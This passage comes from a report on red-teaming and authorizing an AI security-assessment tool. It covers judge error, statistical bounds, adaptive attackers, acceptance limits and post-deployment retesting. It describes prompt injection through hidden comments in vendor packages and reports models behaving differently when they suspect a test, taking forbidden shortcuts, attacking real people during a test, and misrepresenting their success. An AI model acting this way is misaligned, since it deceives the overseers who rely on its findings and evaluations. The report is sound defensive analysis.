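In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both have a true attack success rate of 50 percent, and the judge is right 80 percent of the time on each, but the measured rates are 60 and 46 percent. The measured rates differ because the judge makes different errors on each system. On the first, it correctly identifies 90 percent of successes and counts 30 percent of failures as successes. On the second, those figures are 76 and 16 percent. The choice of judge can also reverse a ranking. In one published test, a rule-based judge gave success rates of 24 percent against Claude Haiku and 40 percent against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a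 ChatGPT judge gave 64 and 36 percent.

When attacks seldom work, the judge's false positives can outnumber the real successes. If 1 percent of attacks succeed, a judge that recognizes 90 percent of the successes but counts 3 percent of the failures as successes will report a success rate of 3.9 percent. A program that reads the tool's "met" or "unmet" field avoids most of this error, but the agency may still need a judge to decide whether an explanation leaked another vendor's data. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's accuracy separately for each system and each attack method. They also found that many studies leave out how the success rates were calculated, and that researchers often can't reconstruct the missing details later. An agency should therefore record every attempt, including the file, the model version, the output and the verdict.

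Even when two tests match in all these ways, their results can differ by chance. Suppose 6 of 40 attacks worked before a repair and 2 of 40 comparable new ones worked after it. If the repair had done nothing, a difference at least this large, in either direction, would still occur about a quarter of the time.

### What a clean result rules out

Suppose testers make 300 attempts and none succeeds. The true success rate may be zero, but it may also be low enough that 300 attempts happened to miss it. If the rate is p and the attempts are independent, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95 percent upper bound is the rate at which a clean result would occur only 5 percent of the time:

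(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1 percent.

For small p, the equation for n attempts simplifies to p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A clean result in 3,000 independent attempts would lower the bound to 0.1 percent.

Attacks on an assessment tool are rarely independent. Ten attacks on one package share its documents and file formats, and if the file converter discards comments from those formats, all ten may fail for the same reason. The within-package correlation, ρ, measures this dependence. When ρ is 0, the result of one attack does not help predict the results of others on the same package, and when ρ is 1, they all succeed or fail together.

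To see what the correlation costs, take a package with m attempts, each with variance v. The variance of the number of successes is the sum of m variances and m(m − 1) covariances, each equal to ρv:

mv + m(m − 1)ρv = mv × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

Independent attempts would have a variance of mv, so the bracket, known as the design effect, is the factor by which the overlap increases the variance. If the 300 attempts come from 30 packages with ten attempts each, and the correlation is 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7. The 300 attempts then give only as much information as about 300 / 3.7 = 81 independent ones, and the bound rises from 1 percent to about 3.7 percent.

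| Packages | Attempts on each | Total attempts | Worth in independent attempts | Upper bound after no successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 | 300 | 81 | 3.7% |
| 30 | 100 | 3,000 | 98 | 3.1% |
| 100 | 3 | 300 | 188 | 1.6% |
| 300 | 1 | 300 | 300 | 1.0% |

Running an automated attacker for longer on the same 30 packages hardly lowers the bound. At this correlation, even an unlimited number of attempts on them provides no more information than 30 / 0.3 = 100 independent attempts, so the bound never falls below 3 percent. To get below that, testers have to build more packages, which is slower and more expensive than generating more attacks.

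The 0.3 is an assumption, and a team cannot check it from a test with no successes. The team could estimate the correlation from an earlier version of the tool that did make errors, or report the bound for several values. The method is also approximate when successes are rare. Still, it is useful for correcting the scope sheet for the 300-control package, which plans 40 versions of each type of attack, five for each of eight controls. With a correlation of 0.3 within each control, those 40 versions provide about as much information as 18 independent ones, so the bound after a test with no successes is about 15 percent instead of 7.

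These bounds apply only to attacks like those tested. If all 300 attempts used hidden comments, the result does not measure how well the tool resists forged logs.

### Attackers who can try again

If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. At 1 percent per attempt, that chance is about 10 percent for 10 attempts, 40 percent for 50 and 95 percent for 300. So if the true rate is at the 1 percent bound, an attacker who makes as many attempts as the testers did will very likely succeed.

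Any service that returns fast feedback and accepts resubmissions, as Project Gatekeeper does, makes such persistence easy. If each assessment takes five minutes, 50 submissions take a little over four hours. Even an honest vendor that believes its control works may keep rewriting the evidence until it passes. The agency therefore needs to know the chance of a false pass within the number of submissions it allows, as well as the chance per submission. In TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Gray Swan similarly argues that the rate at which agents cheat on their tasks should be very close to zero, because they have opportunities to cheat many times a day.

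The formula can overstate the danger when some goals are much harder than others. An average success rate of 1 percent might mean that every control has a 1 percent chance of a false pass on each attempt, or that one control in 100 gets a false pass every time and the rest never do. Fifty attempts on a randomly chosen control would produce at least one false pass 40 percent of the time in the first case but only 1 percent in the second. In CAISI's experiment, the average success rate was 57 percent on one attempt. The formula predicts near-certain success within 25 attempts at that rate, but the measured rate was 80 percent, presumably because almost every attempt at some goals failed.

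An adaptive attacker can succeed more often than the formula predicts because it learns from each attempt. Suppose a vendor's first submission has a 1 percent chance of a false pass, and the tool's explanation of each rejection helps the vendor raise the chance by 0.1 percentage points on the next attempt. The fiftieth submission has only a 5.9 percent chance, but the chance of at least one false pass in the 50 is 83 percent. The vendor can also concentrate on whichever control seems weakest and, after one submission succeeds, reuse the method on its other products.

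Real attacks can improve much faster than this, as Nasr and colleagues' adaptive search did against spotlighting. Testers should therefore receive the same explanations a vendor would and revise their files in response. If the report gives the success rate after 1, 10 and 50 attempts, the official can also see whether limiting resubmissions would help.

### Models that suspect a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it may be in a test, which can change how it behaves. In a UK government test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute. The figure doesn't show how often this suspicion changed what the model did. Anthropic's audit linked such awareness to a choice the model made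 in 43 percent of transcripts. But *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, objects that the company gives little indication of whether the model behaved better or worse as a result.

A model can look safer or less safe in a test than it is in real use. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34 percent of runs on a task designed to tempt it. Adding one line that described the task as a measure of agents' behavior lowered the rate to 7 percent. peralice calls the work tentative. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found the opposite at OpenAI, where six models succeeded less often in a safety test than in comparable real work. The test measured whether coding agents respected warnings,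 and the gap was 10 to 37 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

In Hsu and Arnesen's experiments, telling a model what the test measured made a significant difference, while telling it only that it was under test did not. Infobae reports that models respected the warning in 61.3 percent of attempts when they guessed the test's purpose correctly, but in only 22.8 percent when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions. An assessment tool's model could easily suspect that it is being tested for prompt injection. It may then distrust every comment in the package and resist attacks that would work in normal use.

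More attempts don't remove this bias, because the model may suspect a test in all 300. The 1 percent bound would then apply only when the tool suspects a test. A failure is more informative. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) studied an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people during an AISI test, and found that the model often reasons, without good grounds, that its targets are simulated. It recommends treating bad behavior as important evidence even when the model thinks the setting isn't real. A false pass during a test likewise shows that the tool can be fooled, though perhaps not how often.

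Realistic packages give the model fewer clues that it is being tested. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*, an OpenAI paper, found that models continuing real conversations took the exchange for a test about as rarely as they did in actual use, unlike in traditional evaluations. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* warns that inconsistent responses from simulated software can still give a test away. For an assessment tool, the team can take an old package whose owner has fixed its flaws, alter one piece of evidence and upload the package in the normal way. It can then compare how often the model's written reasoning mentions being tested when it assesses these packages and when it assesses real ones. A low rate is only partly reassuring, because a model may recognize a test without writing that it has. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as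 models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic thinks its models may recognize tests more consistently than researchers believe.

In live sampling, specialists recheck a random selection of the tool's findings from real assessments, where there was no test for it to recognize. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions and found that coding agents severely misrepresented their success in about 2 percent. Live samples will contain few deliberate attacks, and rare failures may take a long time to appear, so live sampling is better for measuring ordinary errors than exploits.

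Test scores can still help in choosing between tools. OpenAI found that models that scored better on the warnings test also tended to do better in real use, even though the scores understated how well they all behaved.

### The "security theater" criticism

Some critics regard AI red teaming as "security theater", a performance that reassures people without protecting them. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) describes the conditions that make this criticism plausible. Companies advertise red teaming when they launch products, and they have strong financial and regulatory reasons to appear safe. Yet the public knows little about how the testers work or whose values determine what counts as harm. The essay is based on the researchers' observations and related studies, and it calls for more research on red teaming rather than abandoning it.

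This criticism is serious for assessment tools. The office that wants the tool may choose the attacks, the denominator, the judge and when testing stops, and can get a low attack success rate without anyone lying. If the testers do find an exploit, the developer can block its exact wording and record it as fixed. The authorizing official learns only that a red team has tested the tool, and may trust it more, as the cadets in Kahn and colleagues' study trusted advisers they believed had been extensively tested. Such an exercise could leave the tool as weak as before and its reviewers less careful, which would be worse than not testing.

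Supporters of red teaming accept part of this. Majumdar and colleagues write that red teaming becomes "merely a performative exercise" unless the organization tracks the problems, ranks them by risk, fixes them and checks that the fixes don't cause new problems.

The best reply is that a red team can produce more than a percentage. Chouldechova and colleagues do not extend their criticism to red teaming that serves as an "existence proof", in which testers produce an example of a failure without trying to measure how often it occurs. One working exploit is enough, and anyone with the file and the same version of the tool can repeat the attack, regardless of who paid for the original test.

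Some evidence also suggests that developers act on what testers find. The time AISI's red teamers needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules rose roughly 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Every system they tested remained vulnerable. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* says the institute works with AI companies to strengthen safeguards using its findings. However, improvements not prompted by those findings may account for much of the increase. Several hours of work also won't deter a vendor with a contract at stake.

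Whether an exercise is just for show depends largely on whether any result could have changed the agency's decision, so there is reason to set acceptance thresholds before testing. It also depends on how the team reports its findings. An engineer can't tell what to fix from "The tool resisted 99 percent of attacks." For the exposed administrator account, the team could report which comment changed the finding, how often it did so compared with harmless text, which model version it affected and how the comment reached the model.

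If all ten attacks in the retest then fail, that result alone rules out only success rates above about 26 percent. The repair's design is better evidence that it works, because an engineer can read the code and confirm that the agency's own scan, and nothing in a vendor's files, decides whether the control passes.

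## Deciding whether the tool may be used

The agency has to turn the red team's findings, which may number in the dozens, into one decision about how far people may rely on the tool. To do this, it ranks the findings, assigns each one an owner, a fix and a retest, and compares the problems that remain with limits it set before testing.

### Ranking the findings

A finding's rank depends on its consequence for the authorization, the access an attacker needs and how reliably testers can reproduce it. Consequence should come first, so a false pass on an exposed administrator account outranks one on an overdue training record, no matter how often the second occurs.

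Among findings with similar consequences, those that require the least access rank highest. An error that occurs without an attacker requires no access, so it ranks first. An exploit that works through an uploaded file ranks above one that requires editing the retrieval store, because any vendor can upload a file but few people can edit the store.

An attack that works only some of the time is more likely to succeed at least once if the agency allows more attempts. In the test of planted comments, version 4 worked in one run out of three. If that is its true rate, a vendor who may submit five times has an 87 percent chance of at least one false pass. The team should therefore rank version 4 almost as high as version 3, which worked every time.

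Scoring each factor from 1 to 5 and multiplying the scores can rank problems in the wrong order. A clumsy phrase that appears in every explanation might score 1 × 5 × 5 = 25, while an insider's edit that makes the tool pass every faulty access control might score 5 × 2 × 2 = 20.

### Linking findings to controls

Agencies organize their assessment reports by control, so a finding that matches no control can easily end up with no one responsible for it. *SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025), a MITRE report, links threats against AI systems to NIST controls. It draws on ATLAS, MITRE's catalog of attacks on AI, and identifies 100 controls that AI may affect. For each threat, it lists the controls that apply to four parts of a system (the operating environment, AI platform, model and data) and describes the risk that remains with those controls in place.

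The main control against attacks through prompts is SI-10, input validation. But Kressel and colleagues warn that even carefully checked input can exploit unknown flaws in a model, so a working input filter doesn't prove that the tool resists hidden instructions. For undiscovered exploits, they list CA-08, penetration testing, and suggest red team exercises, but they accept that none of the listed controls can rule such exploits out.

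The report leaves out fairness, explainability and reliability because they aren't directly related to the security of an AI system. That excludes most systemic harmful outputs. The exclusion makes sense for many AI systems but not for an assessment tool, because its unreliable findings leave other systems insecure. Controls on developer testing (SA-11) and quality metrics (SA-15) are a better fit for unreliable findings. NIST (2026) includes both in an outline of controls for predictive AI.

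Each finding also needs a named person as its owner. Kressel and colleagues note that the provider of an AI service and its customer typically each implement part of a control, so a finding assigned to both may go unaddressed. The table shows how an agency might handle five findings from the hypothetical test.

| Finding | Control | Owner | Fix | Retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A vendor's comment gets the exposed account passed | SI-10, input validation | Developer's lead engineer | Let the agency's own scan decide the finding | Ten attacks, plus a package in which the login page is closed |
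| The tool accepts a policy as proof of practice | SA-11, developer testing | Developer's lead engineer | Require a log or exported settings before a finding of "met" | New seeded defects in the same control family |
| An insider's edit to the retrieval store changes findings | AC-05, separation of duties; AC-06, least privilege | Store's administrator | Require a second person's approval | Attempt the edit from an ordinary staff account |
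| Polished packages get more "met" findings | SA-15, quality metrics | Developer's lead engineer | Extract facts into fixed fields before judging them | New pairs of plain and polished packages |
| Assessors leave false passes in the report | No close match | Head of the assessment office | Have assessors record their own view first | A new trial with different seeded defects |

An agency can check its mapping against OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026), which links 51 generative AI vulnerabilities to controls in 25 frameworks.

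### Tracking open weaknesses

Weaknesses that remain after the retest go into the tool's plan of action and milestones, where each entry names the person responsible and gives a date for each step of the repair.

Under the Pentagon's tailoring guide, if a team cannot fix a high or critical scan finding before deployment, the authorizing official can either refuse to authorize the system or use the plan of action to justify its use and note the remaining risks. A system without enough evidence for a full authorization can get only a conditional one. The first rule concerns scan findings, but an agency can sensibly apply it to a red team's serious findings too.

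An open weakness in most systems endangers mainly that system, but one in an assessment tool endangers every system the tool assesses, and the plans for those systems won't mention it. Each entry therefore needs a temporary restriction as well as a repair date. For the tool that accepts policies as proof, assessors might check all access controls by hand until the repair passes its retest. The entry should also specify what happens if the repair is late, for example that the tool stops assessing access controls, so that the developer faces a consequence for missing the date.

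### Setting limits before testing

An agency that sees the results before setting its limits can usually find a reason to accept them. If a tool catches 80 percent of unmet controls, a program office with a deadline may accept that rate, even if it would have required 95 percent before the test. Setting limits early also lets the red team work out how many cases it has to build. Kressel and colleagues propose that organizations reconsider their tolerance for AI risks in the first step of the Risk Management Framework, before anyone selects or assesses controls.

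The Pentagon's guide doesn't give a starting number. It says that no single set of cybersecurity criteria is sufficient for every system, and that the Pentagon's chief digital and AI office and system owners should set thresholds for model performance. It also says that authorizing officials aren't responsible for a model's performance, although performance figures should inform their decisions. One official may authorize an assessment tool while others sign packages that rely on its findings. The officials who sign those packages accept the risk of the tool's false passes, so they should set the limit on them.

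They can start with the number of false passes on high-impact controls that they would tolerate per package, on average. Call this T. By the earlier formula, the report to the official contains U × (1 − d) × (1 − r) false passes, with U now counting only the unmet high-impact controls and r, as before, the share of false passes that reviewers catch. If that number may not exceed T, the tool's miss rate, 1 − d, can be at most

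T / (U × (1 − r)).

The hypothetical package has 8 unmet high-impact controls. The table assumes that reviewers catch a third of the tool's false passes. The last column gives the number of independent seeded defects the tool must catch, with no misses, to establish the miss rate with 95 percent confidence.

| False passes tolerated per package | Highest acceptable miss rate | Seeded defects to catch without a miss |
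|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.8% | 15 |
| 0.5 | 9.4% | 31 |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 159 |

Officials should also consider the yearly total. At 100 packages a year, a limit of 0.5 false passes per package allows 50 on controls that could let an adversary in. A limit of zero would rule out every tool and every assessor, and the existing process may produce more false passes than the 0.5 limit allows. If assessors working alone miss 12 of the 30 unmet controls, and miss high-impact ones at the same rate, they leave an average of 3.2 false passes among the 8 high-impact ones.

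U should be based on poor packages rather than average ones. A vendor with 16 unmet high-impact controls would get twice as many false passes at the same miss rate, and its software is the kind the agency most needs to catch.

Exploits need a separate limit because an attacker can choose the weakest control. Suppose officials would accept a 1 percent chance that a dishonest vendor gets a false pass within five submissions. The chance per submission could then be at most about 0.2 percent, which would take about 1,500 independent attempts without a success to confirm. Few teams could produce that many. It is more practical to require that every known exploit a vendor could use against a high-impact control be fixed in a way that does not depend on the model detecting the attack.

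The agency also has to limit false alarms, because a tool could avoid every false pass by reporting every control as unmet. For tools that take actions, Qi and colleagues recommend basing release decisions on how an agent works as well as on its results. An agency might therefore limit how often a tool exceeds its permissions or leaves gaps in its logs.

### Options between refusal and reliance

Refusing a tool is appropriate when it misses its limits by a wide margin, or when the supplier won't allow the tests that would show whether it meets them. But refusal leaves the existing process in place, with its delays and missed flaws. Carroll quotes a former intelligence officer who believed that software problems had killed civilians while critical fixes waited for authorization.

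In shadow mode, the tool assesses real packages and the agency records its findings without using them. Assessors can't defer to findings they haven't seen, and the agency learns how the tool handles real evidence. Specialists have to settle each difference between the tool's findings and the assessor's. They also have to recheck a sample of the controls that both found to be met, because both may have made the same mistake. The agency has to pay for both assessments. Shadow mode reveals little about exploits, since vendors gain nothing by fooling a tool whose findings have no effect. It also doesn't prevent leaks, because the tool still reads vendors' secrets.

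An agency can let the tool draft documents but not assess them. This saves typing and leaves every finding to a person. However, the tool may describe a control that doesn't exist, and an assessor may accept the description as evidence. The system owner should attach separate evidence to each drafted claim, and the agency shouldn't later let the tool assess its own drafts.

An agency can use more of the tool's ability by having it give advice that assessors review independently. The review is independent only if assessors form their own view from the evidence before they read the tool's reasoning. If they did this for all 300 controls, the tool would save little time, so an agency might require independent review only for high-impact controls and a random sample of the rest.

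The last option is to rely on the tool without routine review, but only for low-impact systems, whose failure would do limited harm. This saves assessors the most time, but the authorization may be used more widely than the agency intended. Carroll proposes that once any military or intelligence official has authorized certain classes of software, every service should be able to use them. Under such a policy, a minor system that the tool wrongly passed could end up in use across the armed forces. An authorization that relied on the tool should therefore record that fact, so that officials who reuse it know what was not checked.

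### Starting small and excluding nuclear command

Carroll would first try AI reciprocity agents on low-impact, unclassified systems, and extend them to higher classifications only if the trial showed that the benefits outweighed the risks. She would never extend them to nuclear command and control. She proposes these limits for reciprocity agents, not for assessment tools in general, but her worry about collecting details of many systems' weaknesses in one place applies to both.

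The argument for this order is that agencies can learn from mistakes in minor systems, which they can take offline and repair. But Carroll rejects a proposal to skip assessment and penalize vendors afterwards, partly because no financial penalty can undo the compromise of sensitive data or a critical mission. For nuclear command, the tolerable number of false passes is so low that no feasible test could show that a tool stays within it.

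However, success with low-impact systems is weak evidence about other systems. Low-impact packages are usually simpler, and adversaries have less reason to attack them, so each expansion needs its own test. Permanent exclusion also has a drawback, because a tool might catch flaws that people miss in the systems where flaws matter most. For most sensitive systems, an agency could get some of that benefit by letting the tool's "unmet" findings prompt further checks while giving its "met" findings no weight. Even this limited use would require the tool to read about a system's weaknesses, which is reason enough to keep it out of nuclear command.

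### What current rules require

Three sets of federal rules bear on the decision. None of them requires anyone to red team an assessment tool.

| Rules | Status in December 2026 | Do they cover tools that only advise? | Red teaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon tailoring guide | Version 2, July 2025; guidance that cites binding policy | Yes | Main text calls for testing, but not AI red teaming |
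| NIST control overlays | In development, with no public draft of an overlay | Probably, once published | Penetration testing is among the proposed controls; all are optional |
| White House rules on high-impact AI | In force since April 2025 | Only if the output is a principal basis for a consequential decision | Testing before deployment, but not red teaming |

The Pentagon's guide applies to any AI system that the Pentagon or its contractors operate, so it covers tools that only advise. It consists of guidance and best practices, and each part of the Pentagon may choose how to follow it. But the policies it cites are binding, including the requirements for an authorization and a cybersecurity assessment of the model. The guide also describes testing in a realistic, contested environment as necessary to confirm that defenses against supply-chain threats work. Red teaming is a natural way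 to do this testing, but a program could follow the main text without submitting a deceptive package.

An overlay is a set of controls adapted to a particular technology or use. In October 2026, NIST changed "AI" to "Super Intelligence" in the name of its project *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*. According to National Law Review's *The White House Adopts "Super Intelligence" Terminology and Launches SI-Powered America.gov* (2026), a September executive order directed agencies to use the new term, which for now covers the same technologies.

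The project's page lists a concept paper and the January outline for predictive AI, but no draft overlay. NIST had planned to publish the first drafts by the end of June 2026 and finish the series in 2027. An assessment tool built on a language model would fall mainly under a later volume on generative AI, and a tool that takes actions would fall mainly under another volume on agents. The planned overlays divide systems by type of AI rather than by who makes the decision, so they should cover advisory tools. They will still be optional, since NIST lets organizations use only the suggestions that apply to them.

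The threats are also changing while NIST works. The January outline builds on a 2025 list of attacks. In November, NIST (2026) released a draft of a new list focused on agents, open for comment until 18 December.

The White House rules are stricter but may not apply. The Office of Management and Budget's 2025 memo, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, sets minimum practices for "high-impact AI". The term refers to the effects of the AI's use, not the impact level of the system under assessment. According to National Law Review, AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect rights or safety. Federal Budget IQ's *White House Shifts AI Policy Direction* lists the relevant effects, including those on critical infrastructure and on information the government marks as sensitive or classified. A decision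 to authorize a system that handles such information could well qualify.

Agencies must test high-impact AI before deployment, assess its effects, monitor its performance and provide human oversight. According to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*, they had a year from the publication of OMB's memo to document compliance, and must disclose any waivers. If a tool performs poorly, OMB requires a plan to stop using it until the agency has corrected the problem. If the agency can't adequately reduce the risk, it must stop using the tool permanently.

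Whether an advisory tool qualifies depends on the meaning of "principal basis". Mondaq's *Watch What the Federal Government Does Not What It Says* notes that OMB wants agencies to manage risks from AI that informs or influences a decision. But agencies can read the category narrowly. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports that the government's personnel office thinks AI that supports the evaluation of job applicants likely falls outside it. An agency could argue the same about a tool that supports an assessor.

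That argument is weak if the assessor rarely disagrees with the tool. A brief human check could then take the tool out of the high-impact category even though the decision still rests on the tool's findings. An agency can ask whether the official could have reached the same decision, with similar confidence, without those findings. If not, the agency should treat the tool as high-impact.

OMB also excludes AI used as a component of a national security system, which other policies govern. Agencies that run such systems are under pressure to adopt AI faster, as DiMolfetta reported in June 2026 in *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*. An agency that wants an adversarial test should write it into the contract for the tool, along with the access its testers will need.

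### The decision for the 300-control package

Before testing, the officials who would rely on the tool set three limits for the hypothetical agency:

1. The report may contain an average of at most 0.5 false passes on high-impact controls, even at the pessimistic end of the estimate.
2. No known exploit available to a vendor may be able to produce such a false pass.
3. The tool may raise false alarms on at most 10 percent of the controls that are met.

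The most serious finding is the planted comment that hid the exposed administrator account. The repair passes its retest, and an engineer confirms from the code that the assessment of that control now depends only on the agency's own scan. The red team marks the finding as fixed for this control.

The model still follows instructions in hidden comments. Scans are enough to judge 5 of the 8 unmet high-impact controls, but the other 3 depend on documents, such as records of who reviewed the access logs. A vendor could still use a hidden comment to make the tool pass those 3, so the tool fails the second limit if its findings are accepted without another check.

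Ordinary errors are also a problem. The tool misses 20 percent of unmet controls, so it would falsely pass an average of 1.6 of the 8 unmet controls. Reviewers who catch a third of these false passes would reduce the average to about 1.1, still more than twice the first limit. The tool does meet the third limit, with 27 false alarms on 270 controls.

The agency therefore tries another arrangement. It uses scan results to decide whether the controls that scans can test are met. For the other high-impact controls, an assessor records a finding before seeing the tool's, and the agency investigates further if either finding is "unmet". In a test with seeded defects, the scans miss 2 of 100, and the assessors and tool together miss 6 of 60. The expected number of false passes is 5 × 0.02 + 3 × 0.10 = 0.4, which is within the limit. But the true miss rates could plausibly be as high as 6 and 19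 percent, which would raise the expected number to almost 0.9.

That pessimistic figure rules out the arrangement for packages of this size. If the agency's low-impact systems have half as many unmet high-impact controls, in the same proportions, their pessimistic figure is about 0.44, which meets the limit. The arrangement also meets the second limit, because the assessor's finding no longer depends on the tool's, so a hidden comment can't produce a false pass by itself.

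| Use | Decision |
|---|---|
| Unclassified, low-impact systems | Advice, with scans or an assessor's independent finding for every high-impact control |
| Larger packages, including this one | Shadow mode |
| Drafting descriptions of controls | Allowed if the owner attaches evidence and another assessor reviews the package without the tool |
| Classified systems | Refused, because nobody has tested the tool on them |
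| Nuclear command and control | Permanently excluded |

The official authorizes the tool with these conditions. The plan of action has open entries for two problems, that the tool accepts policies as proof and that it favors polished packages. Each entry has a temporary restriction and a date. The authorization covers only the model version the team tested.

For now, the tool runs in shadow mode. Human assessors review the vendor's package, and the agency stores the tool's 300 findings where the assessors can't see them. Shadow mode alone would be a slow way to justify wider use, because each package includes only a few high-impact controls that scans can't verify. Finding ways to verify more of these controls by scanning would help sooner.

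## Testing after deployment

Within months, the supplier may replace the model version that the hypothetical agency authorized. The developer also edits prompts, staff add documents to the retrieval store, NIST revises the control catalog and researchers publish new attacks. Assessors who questioned many findings in the first month may question few by the sixth, while vendors learn what kind of package passes review. Tests in controlled settings can't account for the conditions of real use, as *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) points out, so even a tool that nobody alters can fail in unexpected ways.

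### How quickly the tested version can disappear

In January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon's chief digital and AI office to arrange a schedule with vendors that would let it deploy their latest models within 30 days of public release. His memo, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (2026), makes meeting that deadline a primary criterion for buying models and lists authorizations and testing among the areas where "blockers" must be removed. Thirty days is barely enough for an assessment tool, because the four-week red team exercise on the scope sheet would leave two days to fix any problems.

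War on the Rocks describes the memo as requiring adoption within 30 days, but the memo's wording is slightly looser. It calls for a schedule that "enables" deployment that quickly and doesn't order every program to switch each time. An agency can reasonably keep an assessment tool on the tested version until the new one passes, if its contract requires the supplier to keep the old one available. The Pentagon is also buying interchangeable components from several companies, according to Federal News Network's *The Pentagon is rewriting how it buys AI* (2026), so the next model may come from a different developer.

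Practice has been slower than the target. In June, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in 'early July', OpenAI says* (Konkel and Kelley, 2026) reported that OpenAI expected ChatGPT to reach the Pentagon's generative AI platform in early July. It arrived on 31 August, after months of security testing, according to *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026). But that was a product's first approval, and updates to a product already on the platform may come with much less notice. Delay also carries a risk, because the best new models resist hidden instructions much better than older ones. An agency that stays with the tested version for too long may be using a model that is easier to attack.

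Project Gatekeeper will change before many people have used it. In *Army plans to work with OpenAI on Project Gatekeeper* (Harper, 2026), Chiulli said on 20 November that the Army would integrate AI models in the next quarter, starting with OpenAI and probably adding other commercial and open-source providers later. A red team that tested the platform at its October launch would therefore have tested it without these models. According to *As Project Gatekeeper goes live, Army plans integration with frontier AI models* (Mitchell, 2026), the Army wants the models to strengthen its existing security tools, combine those tools' reports and help set priorities for fixes. Chiulli also plans to invite proposals for different "harnesses", the software that gives a model its files and handles its answers.

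He wants vendors to use their own model keys so that only they can see the logs on their code. This protects trade secrets, but a vendor's account could move to a new model version without the Army knowing. Besides listing the permitted versions, the Army could record the version behind each finding and rerun a sample of submissions through its own account. If the vendor's results differ from the Army's more often than two Army runs differ from each other, the Army should investigate the vendor's settings.

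### What the Pentagon's guide requires

Section 3.1.6 of the Pentagon's tailoring guide requires monitoring. An authorizing official may accept the risk of going without it, but has to justify this in the plan of action and in a formal exception to policy. Monitoring should detect behavior that people would not expect from the model's training, and "chaff", which is junk data sent to influence the model's outputs. It should also detect queries designed to make monitoring more expensive. For example, an attacker could flood an assessment tool with hundreds of near-identical submissions to hide the few that probe its responses.

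The guide also calls for vulnerability and code scans whenever a team adds a model, and for a review of security controls at least once a year. A scan may find an unsafe software library, but it won't show that the new model treats a written policy as proof that people follow it. A yearly review is too infrequent for a model that changes every few months.

The guide sets no thresholds and no frequency for measuring performance. Rao and colleagues, who drew on workshops with more than 10 federal agencies and about 200 outside experts, also list the best frequency as an open question. An agency therefore has to write its own schedule, and should do so before the tool goes into use. Under the guide, that is also when teams should define the conditions for retraining a model.

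### Which changes trigger which tests

A regression suite is a fixed set of cases that a team reruns to check whether a change has broken something. The suite for the hypothetical tool might contain 50 seeded defects, 25 past exploits, 15 controls that are met and 10 attempts to obtain another vendor's data. Running each case three times gives 300 runs, which a program can complete and score in an afternoon. A full red team exercise repeats the four-week search for new failures. Between these tests, the team sends packages with planted flaws through the live service on random dates, without warning the assessors or the supplier.

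| Change | Test |
|---|---|
| New model generation or a different developer's model | Full red team exercise, with the new model in shadow mode until it passes |
| Minor model update or new settings | Regression suite |
| Edited prompt, harness or file converter | Regression suite, plus new attacks on the edited part |
| New documents in the retrieval store | Nightly run of the cases that draw on the store |
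| New permission to take actions | Full red team exercise on those actions |
| Revised control | New seeded defects for that control |
| Use on more important systems | Full red team exercise with packages from such systems |
| Newly published attack | Trial within a week, then a place in the suite |
| Assessors overturn fewer findings than before | Unannounced test |
| No known change | Unannounced test about once a month; full red team exercise once a year |

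A full red team exercise after every edit would cause delays like the one Wills describes, in which a COVID-19 contact-tracing app spent six months in security review because of a one-line code change. But the length of an edit is a poor guide to its effect, since one line in a prompt can alter every finding. A better rule is to run the test suite after each edit and move to a full exercise if the results get worse.

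The US National Security Agency and its partners recommend a full evaluation of an updated model's accuracy, performance and security before it goes into use, according to Industrial Cyber's *New NSA guidance identifies need to update AI systems*. For minor updates, an agency can follow this advice by running a test suite that covers all three, and search for new attacks only when the changes are larger.

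The team should compare the old and new versions case by case, because a new version might catch more defects overall but miss several that the old one caught, in areas that assessors have learned not to check. Suppose the two versions differ on 9 of the 50 seeded defects, and the old version caught 8 of those 9. By the sign test used earlier for polished packages, a split this uneven would occur by chance only about 4 percent of the time. If a past exploit on a high-impact control works again, the team should stop the update without waiting for a statistical test.

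### Checks on live work

Seeding defects in the work queue tests the tool and its reviewers together, because the assessor receives them as ordinary work. A named official has to withdraw each one before signature, as with the marked packages on the scope sheet. Under continuous authorization, the pipeline also has to block the seeded version from release.

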